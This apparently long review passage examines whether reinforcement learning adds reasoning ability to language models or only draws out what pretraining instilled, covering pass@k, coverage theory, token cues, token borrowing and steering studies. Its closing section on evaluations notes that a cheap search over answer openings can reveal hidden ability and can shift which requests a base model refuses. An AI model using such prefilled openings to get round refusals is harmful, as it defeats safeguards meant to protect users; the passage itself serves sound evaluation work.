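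| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 combinations | 3% → 38% | 2% → 24% | 9% → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combinations | 18% → 48% | 63% → 99% | 7% → 32% |
| F and G, plus 300 combinations | 89% → 100% | 99% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

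All three models in the third row performed F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, but two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because they never produced a complete solution that could be rewarded. A hundred examples of combinations were enough for those two to start learning.

Gemma looks like an exception because it went from zero to 50%. But Qu examined the training logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts before reinforcement learning began. Those few successes in 128,000 attempts were apparently enough to start from. Gemma had this ability despite scoring zero on the test, so a pass@k of zero doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

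Many of these gains in coverage are large, unlike those Yue and colleagues found. Qu attributes the difference to the two studies looking at models in different states. If a model already produces full solutions fairly often, training mostly raises pass@1. If it can produce the parts of a solution but rarely combines them, training can raise pass@64 as well. If it never combines them, training has no full solutions to reinforce.

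The models in the second row do not fit this scheme neatly. They still failed nearly every test of G on its own, but they used G successfully inside longer solutions and improved with training. Qu accepts that no one has yet shown that testing the parts separately predicts anything that the rate of complete solutions does not.

Qu cites work by Bansal and colleagues (2026) in which reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved results even when the model had many attempts, while the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning mainly narrowed the range of the model's answers. If so, some of the narrowing that researchers attribute to RLVR may depend on the supervised fine-tuning that came before it.

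### Controlling what the model saw first

Outsiders don't know exactly what data models such as Qwen2.5 were trained on, so they can't tell whether a solution that appears after RLVR was new to the model. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training their own models from scratch. These tiny models, with 100 million weights, learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems of various lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

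Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128 on problems of 2 to 10 operations, as the elicitation account predicts. The base model occasionally solved problems with 11 to 14 operations and almost never solved those with 15 to 20. But training on the 11-to-14 range raised pass@128 on both ranges, by as much as 42%. Training on problems that were too easy or too hard helped much less. They call the productive range the model's "edge of competence" and suggest re-measuring it as the model improves, since it will shift to harder problems.

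A second experiment varied the setting of the problems, for example a school instead of a zoo. Pretraining included long problems in one setting but only two-operation problems in the other. When the second setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning did not transfer the ability to solve long problems to that setting. At 1%, the ability transferred, even to problems with 20 operations. The model had not been trained on long problems in that setting, so its success was not recall, but it did require some exposure to the setting's basic steps.

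This is the most convincing reconciliation of the two sides so far. Pretraining covers mathematics and coding tests heavily, and on these RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. On problems slightly beyond what pretraining covered, it can help the model solve what it couldn't before. Zhang and colleagues also found that using part of a fixed training budget for ordinary text prediction on the harder problems, before reinforcement learning, beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest ones.

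*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) comes closer to the elicitation view. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic problems in which numbers wrap around at 11 and have unfamiliar names. Half the problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and the other half gave the result and asked for the starting number. One version of the model was trained to solve both kinds by working forwards, another by working backwards, and a third by choosing randomly between the two methods. All three versions got about 80% of short problems right.

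During reinforcement learning on longer problems, the forwards-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backwards-only version at about 50%, because each mastered the problems that suited its method but made no progress on the others. The version that had seen both methods reached at least 95%. Most of its gain came from learning to match the method to the problem, and a smaller part came from carrying out each method more accurately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new method emerge in any of the runs.

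They draw a lesson about pretraining data from this, but they controlled only the fine-tuning data and did not choose the model's pretraining. They also gave the model 1,024 training problems and two methods that were together sufficient, so it had little need to invent a third. The experiment shows how much a model can gain from selection alone, but it is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can't produce new methods under other conditions.

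Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, approach the question mathematically. They ask how often good answers from the training data are at least N times rarer in the model than in the data:

Cov_N = P[π_data(y | x) / π_model(y | x) ≥ N].

Unlike pass@k, a low value is good. Chen and colleagues prove that a low value is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the best one. They also show that the average mismatch between model and data, measured by the KL divergence, puts a ceiling on the problem:

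Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e).

If the divergence is 2 and N is 1,000, at most 34% of good answers are that rare under the model. Raising N to a million attempts lowers this limit only to 16%. Models can do much better than the limit in practice, but in experiments with a graph-reasoning task, coverage sometimes got worse while the model's fit to the data kept improving. A lower pretraining loss therefore does not guarantee a better starting point for reinforcement learning, even though it predicted the outcome well in the chess experiments described earlier.

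The theory supports the idea that post-training depends on what pretraining makes reachable, but the proof applies to best-of-N, not GRPO. For GRPO, Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary". They also assume that the pretraining data contain good answers, so the theory doesn't apply to skills that are absent from the data.

Base models can lack simple reasoning abilities. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) trained 64 base models from scratch, with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. When a short text stated a person's birth year, the models could report it at least 99% of the time. But when the text said that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, alongside two similar pairs, almost none could give Bob's year more often than the 33% expected from guessing. The largest Transformers reached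 about 50%, but most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the text also contained 500 unrelated tokens.

Allen-Zhu did not apply reinforcement learning to these models. The argument that post-training would struggle to add the missing skill is based on earlier experiments. In one of them, a model pretrained only on flawless solutions could not later learn to correct errors without roughly as much training as pretraining had taken. The test also required an immediate answer. A model that first wrote "Bob was born in the same year as Ann" would face two easy questions instead of one hard one, and RLVR trains models to write out such steps. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do without writing out its reasoning than of the limits of a reasoning model.

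### What changes inside the model

All these studies judge models by their answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looks at the internal activity as well, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks this activity down into features that people can often interpret. The researchers trained one autoencoder on a base model and all its checkpoints together, so that each feature meant the same thing throughout. ("Base" here is the starting point for reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already had some post-training.)

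Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger were mostly related to layout, such as breaks between steps, arithmetic signs and the markers around formulas. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity without changing its weights. The share of answers that were both correct and in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, close to the 17.5% reached after reinforcement learning. Accuracy regardless of format changed much less. Most of the apparent improvement in mathematics early in training came from the model learning to put its answer where the checker could find it.

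A separate test used 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding but solved after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by the model before training | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The model could already solve these problems, and they were not very hard for it. A model that succeeds almost a quarter of the time needs only a little more consistency. We know what reinforcement learning did on grade-school problems, but not what it would do on problems at the edge of the model's ability.

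After 2,000 more training steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Better formatting can't explain the gain, which the researchers describe as a modest improvement in reasoning. It is unclear whether the extra training also widened coverage, because the 64-attempt test used a different model.

### Can small models tell us about frontier mathematics?

In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, along with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard. An efficient method for doing so would also solve a huge range of other problems that researchers believe are intractable. According to Scott Aaronson's "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said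 that the proof contains a completely new construction.

This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model can only repeat what it has already seen, but Yue and colleagues do not quite make that claim. They compare a trained model's solutions with what its base model could produce. Moshkovitz was comparing the construction with the mathematical literature, and a base model might have some tiny chance of producing a construction that no mathematician has thought of. A model that selects among known methods can also produce something new, because a long enough sequence of familiar steps can lead to a new result.

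Results from the small-model studies may also not carry over to large training runs. The GRPO run in the first table used about 460,000 sampled answers, compared with 5.3 million for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is already an old model. Most of the studies used problems with short, known answers and did not let the model run programs, consult sources or revise its work after feedback. Most importantly, the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains can build on each other. If each round of training brings slightly harder problems within reach, a long run on steadily harder material could end far from the base model, even though each round started from something the model could already occasionally do. A few hundred steps on a fixed set of problems would not show this effect.

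In conference slides on the same study, however, Yue reports that the base model's advantage in coverage also held in a preliminary check on Magistral-medium. That model, from mid-2025, was trained purely with RLVR, and its reasoning was close to the frontier of the time. But one check on a model now well over a year old is limited evidence about the systems of late 2026.

Yue does not think the limit is built into reinforcement learning. The slides cite AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in one game against a human champion was a strategy it had discovered itself. Language has vastly more possible sequences than Go, so language models start from pretraining, which makes some right answers common enough to reward but also keeps the search close to familiar text. Yue's suggested remedies include problems at the edge of the model's ability, better exploration methods, feedback before a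 solution is complete, and access to tools and outside information. Developers already use several of these at a far larger scale than academic researchers can.

A proof such as OpenAI's can't show which of these ingredients mattered, because the system that produced it differs from a base model in all its post-training, and possibly in its tools, instructions and computing budget. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, someone would have to compare the base model with versions trained with and without the reinforcement learning stage, giving each the same tools, checker and budget.

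Even that experiment could not show that the base model would never have found the proof. If the base model failed 10,000 times in a row, we could be 95% confident only that its chance of success on each attempt was below about 1 in 3,300. The experiment could still show that reinforcement learning made the proof achievable in practice.

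## How little does it take to make a base model reason?

If post-training only brings out abilities that a base model already has, a much smaller intervention might bring them out too. Researchers first tested this idea on conversation, where a thousand example answers achieved much of the effect. By 2026, they could make some base models solve competition problems as well as their post-trained versions by supplying the first two tokens of the answer.

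### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which style or format to use with people. They called this the superficial alignment hypothesis. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, mostly from online forums and how-to articles, without reinforcement learning. People judged its answers at least as good as those of the RLHF-trained text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

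The prompts were requests for text such as trip itineraries and alternate histories, and the measure was human preference. As with InstructGPT, this kind of success is weak evidence of multi-step inference ability.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence in individual tokens. They had an aligned model answer 1,000 questions. At each position in the answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how it ranked the aligned model's token. For Llama 2 7B and its RLHF-trained chat version, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The tokens that differed most were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and words used in refusals, and the models differed most near the start of an answer.

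They then wrote a prompt containing general instructions and three assistant-style example answers. With this prompt and no further training, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the aligned versions on a varied set of requests.

This is good evidence that, in conversation, RLHF mostly changes style. But at every position, the base model was given text that the aligned model had written, and a model can predict the next word of a good answer without being able to produce such an answer alone.

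The hypothesis fit reasoning tasks less well. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 worked solutions from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses to these problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84% of the time and the GSM8K copy's less than 1%.

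Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. About 100 examples were enough to remove most formatting errors, while reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew. They concluded that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. But steady improvement doesn't prove that the model gained a new ability, and they acknowledge that it may have learned to apply its reasoning more effectively.

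### How to measure a small change

Part of the disagreement came from measuring different things. Some researchers counted training examples, others the number of weights that changed, and others pointed out that a prompt changes no weights at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all of these on one scale, the length of a computer program:

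C(T_δ | θ) is the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T when it has access to model θ.

A program might contain a prompt, some compressed training data or a set of changes to the weights. Its length includes all of this, but not the model or standard software. Nobody can calculate the minimum length, so any program that works gives only an upper limit on it. The hypothesis is that many tasks need only a short program when a pretrained model is available, but a very long one otherwise.

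In tests on mathematics, translation and instruction-following, programs as small as 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, were enough for strong performance on some tasks. But a model that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance. After post-training, far shorter programs reached the same level. By this measure, post-training makes it much easier to reach good performance that pretraining has already made possible.

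The measure leaves out how hard it is to find the program. Specifying a two-token opening from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes only 2 × log₂(100,000), or about 33 bits, but that figure doesn't include the effort of discovering which two tokens work.

### Two tokens worth 36 points

Wang and colleagues noticed that half of Olmo-3-7B's correct answers to MATH-500, the 500-problem version of MATH, started with a full stop and a blank line, compared with 14% of its incorrect ones. They therefore started every answer with the two tokens that had worked on the school-music problem: the full stop with its blank line, then "Okay". They call such an opening a token cue. For Qwen3-14B, the cue was "Alright" followed by a comma.

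The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one attempt. "RL" is the same base model after RLVR, with no supervised fine-tuning first.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | RL | Qwen3-14B | With cue | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 87 | 87 |
| AIME 2024 | 12 | 23 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 | 23 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 22 |

Olmo's low score without a cue is an average over answers with good and bad openings. In one set of 2,000 answers, Olmo was right 72% of the time when it happened to start with the full stop and blank line, but 25% of the time when it started with a full stop and a single line break. The second opening was about twice as common.

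The cue lengthens answers from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, but length doesn't explain the gain. Random opening tokens also made answers longer but didn't help as much. When Wang and colleagues cut all answers off at the same length, answers with the cue did better at every cutoff from 1,000 tokens up.

### Finding a cue without an answer key

To find a cue, the researchers first listed the 20 openings of at most two tokens that the base model was most likely to write, on average, across 100 practice problems. They then tried each opening on 30 problems, sampling 16 answers to each problem, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most.

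They measured agreement by entropy,

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a),

where p(a) is the share of the 16 attempts that gave answer a. If all 16 attempts agree, H is zero. If 14 agree and the other two each give a different answer, it is 0.67 bits. If the attempts split evenly among four answers, it is 2 bits. For Olmo, the average was 1.46 bits without a cue and 0.44 with the one they selected.

This calculation doesn't use the correct answers. It works because separate attempts that reason soundly tend to reach the same answer, while flawed attempts usually reach different ones. A model's attempts can also agree on a wrong answer, so the method could fail elsewhere, but it did well here. When the researchers later tested 500 openings against the correct answers, the best one beat the one they had chosen by only 1.1 percentage points.

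The search covers only openings the model is already likely to write. "Okay" by itself raised accuracy to 75%, but it ranked 542nd on average among possible first tokens, so the search would never have found it.

### What reinforcement learning did to the opening

When Wang and colleagues trained the two models with GRPO, both learned to write the cues themselves. The probability of Olmo's cue rose from 14% to 65%, and the probability of Qwen's rose from 4% to 58%. Given the same preceding text, the base and trained models differed most over the first two tokens and much less after that.

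The researchers then had one version of Olmo begin each answer and another finish it, switching just after the first blank line.

| Opening written by | Rest written by | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Base | RL | 43.7% |
| RL | RL | 75.1% |
| RL | Base | 77.7% |

For this model and this test, the opening cue accounted for essentially all of the gain. A crude edit to the weights supports this. The researchers used ten practice problems to change one matrix in the last layer so that the cue became 95% likely, and accuracy rose nearly as much as when they supplied the cue by hand.

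### Why "chicken" can mean "think"

The cue works because of the training data. Olmo's pretraining ended with a stage called mid-training, which used selected material that included model-written examples of step-by-step reasoning, and 83% of these examples began with "Okay".

Wang and colleagues repeated part of this stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout. A model trained on the original text was right 2.4% of the time when its answer had to begin with "Chicken", and in one case it made up a problem about chicken nuggets. After the edit, the same opening gave 37.2% accuracy, almost the same as "Okay" in that model. In another version, they also put "Okay" at the start of questions. The model then responded to "Okay" by writing another question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

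Instructions worked in a similar way. After the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, the instruction "Think duck duck goose" raised accuracy slightly more than "Think step by step" did.

These experiments also complicate the claim that base models can reason. Olmo had already read a large amount of reasoning written by other models, some of which had probably been trained with reinforcement learning. A base model that has read less of this material may have less reasoning ability for a cue to bring out. None of the cues the researchers tried on Llama 3.1 8B had much effect.

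A cue also does not replace full post-training. The released Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through several stages of post-training, solves 96.5% of MATH-500, while the base model with its cue solves 78%.

### Borrowing one token in 25

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried similar interventions on harder problems and found that the opening mattered less. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and tested it on all 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

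To find where the gain came from, they ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text and compared their most probable next tokens at each step. If the tokens matched, the base model sampled a token as usual. If not, they added the trained model's choice to the answer, and both models continued from there. The tokens differed at only about 4% of positions.

| Method | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
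|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same, using the base model's own first choice wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 51% |
| Trained model's choice wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", so the second row shows the effect of that word alone. The third row shows the effect of only turning off random sampling where the models disagree. That helped a little, but most of the remaining gain required using the trained model's choices.

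A few borrowed tokens can redirect a whole solution because every later token depends on them. The combined system's answers averaged about 6,200 tokens, nearly as long as the trained model's and almost twice as long as the base model's. The combined system also kept more of the base model's variety than the trained model did. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5%, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

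In a sample of successful answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were changes to ordinary wording. "Wait" and similar words made up less than 3%, but they were the easiest to imitate, so Zhang and colleagues wrote rules that inserted them into the base model's answers. One rule forced "Wait" whenever the model began a new section straight after a formula, and accuracy dropped to 4.5%. Another inserted it whenever it was among the model's five most likely tokens. Every answer that received six or more of these insertions was wrong, even though the trained model used the word about 5.7 times per answer.

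### Power sampling

Power sampling, which Karan and Du introduced in 2025, needs no extra training or second model. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power, here 4, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. An answer that was three times as likely as another becomes 81 times as likely.

Power sampling sharpens the probabilities of complete answers, which is different from sharpening each token choice. Suppose a model starts with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. A branches into six equally likely solutions, while B leads to only one. Sharpening the first choice alone raises the chance of A to 84%. Power sampling starts from the probabilities of the complete solutions, which are 10% for each of A's and 40% for B's, and raises the chance of B to 98%. There are too many possible answers to list, so power sampling repeatedly proposes rewrites of parts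 of an answer and accepts or rejects them according to their probability.

Karan and Du reported that power sampling came close to matching GRPO on MATH-500. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit on that benchmark, where power sampling raised the scores of three base models by 2 to 4 points, or 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Power sampling did not consistently improve scores on the AIME. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on the 2022 to 2024 problems was 10.0% with or without it.

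The likely reason is that power sampling cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It multiplies an answer's probability by a factor that depends on how probable the answer already was, whereas reinforcement learning uses a factor that depends on the reward. Both help when the model's most probable solution is right, but on AIME problems it is usually wrong. Repetitive text can also be highly probable, and the share of AIME answers that ended in repetition nearly doubled.

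### Why the two studies differ

On MATH-500, the opening accounted for nearly all of Olmo's gain, while on the AIME it accounted for about a third of Qwen3-4B's. Much of this difference comes from the difficulty of the problems, since Olmo's cue recovered only about half of the gain on AIME 2024 (11 of 23 points). A good start may help less on harder problems because their solutions are longer and leave more room for later mistakes.

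Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B with its cue did better on AIME 2024 than its trained version. But Wang and colleagues trained that version fairly modestly, for 300 steps on 7,500 problems, with answers limited to 4,096 tokens. Zhang and colleagues trained for 460 steps on a larger set of problems. A stronger run would have produced a larger gain to explain.

The prompts also differed. Both teams tested the Qwen3-4B base model on MATH-500. With a plain prompt, Wang and colleagues measured 55% without a cue and 72% with one. Zhang and colleagues used a conversation format and measured 71% without a cue. The limits on answer length also differed, but the conversation format probably already provided much of the benefit of a cue. The cue "Alright" came from the trained model's habits, whereas the search described above chose "To determine" for the base model, so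 a better cue might have recovered more than 35%.

The two sets of results on individual tokens are compatible. Wang and colleagues found small differences after the opening, but they averaged over many answers at each position. A few important disagreements, scattered among thousands of tokens on which the models agree, would hardly change that average.

### Knowing how and knowing when

One interpretation of the later tokens is that the base model has the necessary skills but uses them at the wrong moments. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by intervening in a model's internal activity instead of its text.

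They first used a sparse autoencoder to sort the sentences in a trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they found a direction in the base model's internal activity that made it more likely to produce that behaviour. Finally, they let the base model write the answers. Whenever the trained model would have chosen a different next token, they used the trained model's internal activity to decide which behaviour to encourage in the base model.

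For four models trained only with reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the difference in accuracy on mathematics tests while steering between 5% and 12% of tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions, it recovered 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitating a stronger model can teach new ones.

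The choice of behaviour and the choice of where to steer both mattered. In two of the pairs, choosing the behaviour at random cut the recovery from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions made the smaller model perform worse than the unaided base model and left the larger one with a recovery of 28%.

The result is weaker for larger models on harder problems. For models with 7 or 32 billion weights, the recovery was 88% to 94% on GSM8K but only 49% to 60% on the two sets of MATH problems. The researchers also trained the steering directions to reproduce the trained model's next tokens, so the directions may carry some of that model's knowledge. They acknowledge that the low figure for imitation could partly be due to a failure to find the right directions.

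### Do few changed tokens mean that little was learned?

The number of tokens that change is a poor guide to how much a model has learned. If a model must make ten independent decisions correctly to solve a problem, raising its accuracy on each from 80% to 85% adds only half a correct decision per solution on average, but nearly doubles its chance of solving the problem, from 11% to 20%.

Very little learning is needed to account for the part of the gain that comes from the opening, because someone could specify that change without already having the trained model. The same two tokens work for every problem, and a search on the base model finds them.

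The later tokens are different, because the right choice depends on the problem. The base model's uncertainty predicted well where the trained model would choose a different token, which suggests that the base model contains useful information about when its choices need correcting. Zhang and colleagues could not use this information to improve the answers. Choosing the right token at those points remained hard, and their fixed rules made the results worse, although they did not test rules learned from data.

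The contrast is clearer in program length. The opening takes about 33 bits, while the system that takes 4% of its tokens from a second model needs that model's 4 billion weights, or about 8 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. A much shorter program might do the same thing, but nobody has produced one by counting tokens.

This supports a middle position. The base model writes 96% of the tokens and can continue correctly after each borrowed one, so it already had most of what it needed to solve these problems. But knowing which step to take next, and when to stop and check, is a large part of what people mean by reasoning, so a model that learns this has learned something substantial even if none of the steps are new to it.

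### What a failed test shows

These experiments show that a low score can be misleading when developers and outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. After Wang and colleagues trained Olmo-3-32B with reinforcement learning, it solved 90% of MATH-500 with the prompt used in training. With another reasonable prompt, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning, it solved 54%. Adding a two-token cue to the second prompt raised the score to 92%. For a smaller trained model, a cue raised the score on GSM8K from 6% to 72%.

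Anyone who can run an open model and control the start of its answers can look for such a cue. The search used fewer than 10,000 sampled answers for each model and prompt, and needed no answer key or change to the weights. An evaluator who tries only one prompt may miss an ability that a user could find with a search this small. The opening of the answer also affected which requests the base model refused, so tests of refusal have the same weakness.

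No single elicitation method is enough. Cues barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, which solved under 1% of MATH-500 with the plain prompt, but four worked examples raised its score to 19%. A badly chosen cue can also hide ability. One that suited the base version of Qwen3-4B lowered the finished model's score by 10 points in thinking mode.

The problem is most serious for base models and models trained with one narrow prompt format, and smallest for models that have been through full post-training. The cue added less than 2 points to the instruction-following version of Olmo-3-7B and nothing to the version trained to think at length.

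Evaluators can reduce the risk by trying several prompts, worked examples and openings, making repeated attempts, and reporting the best result. Even that may not be enough on hard tasks. The opening "Alright" recovered only a third of what reinforcement learning added on the AIME, so a test of what somebody could achieve by training the model further needs to include some training.
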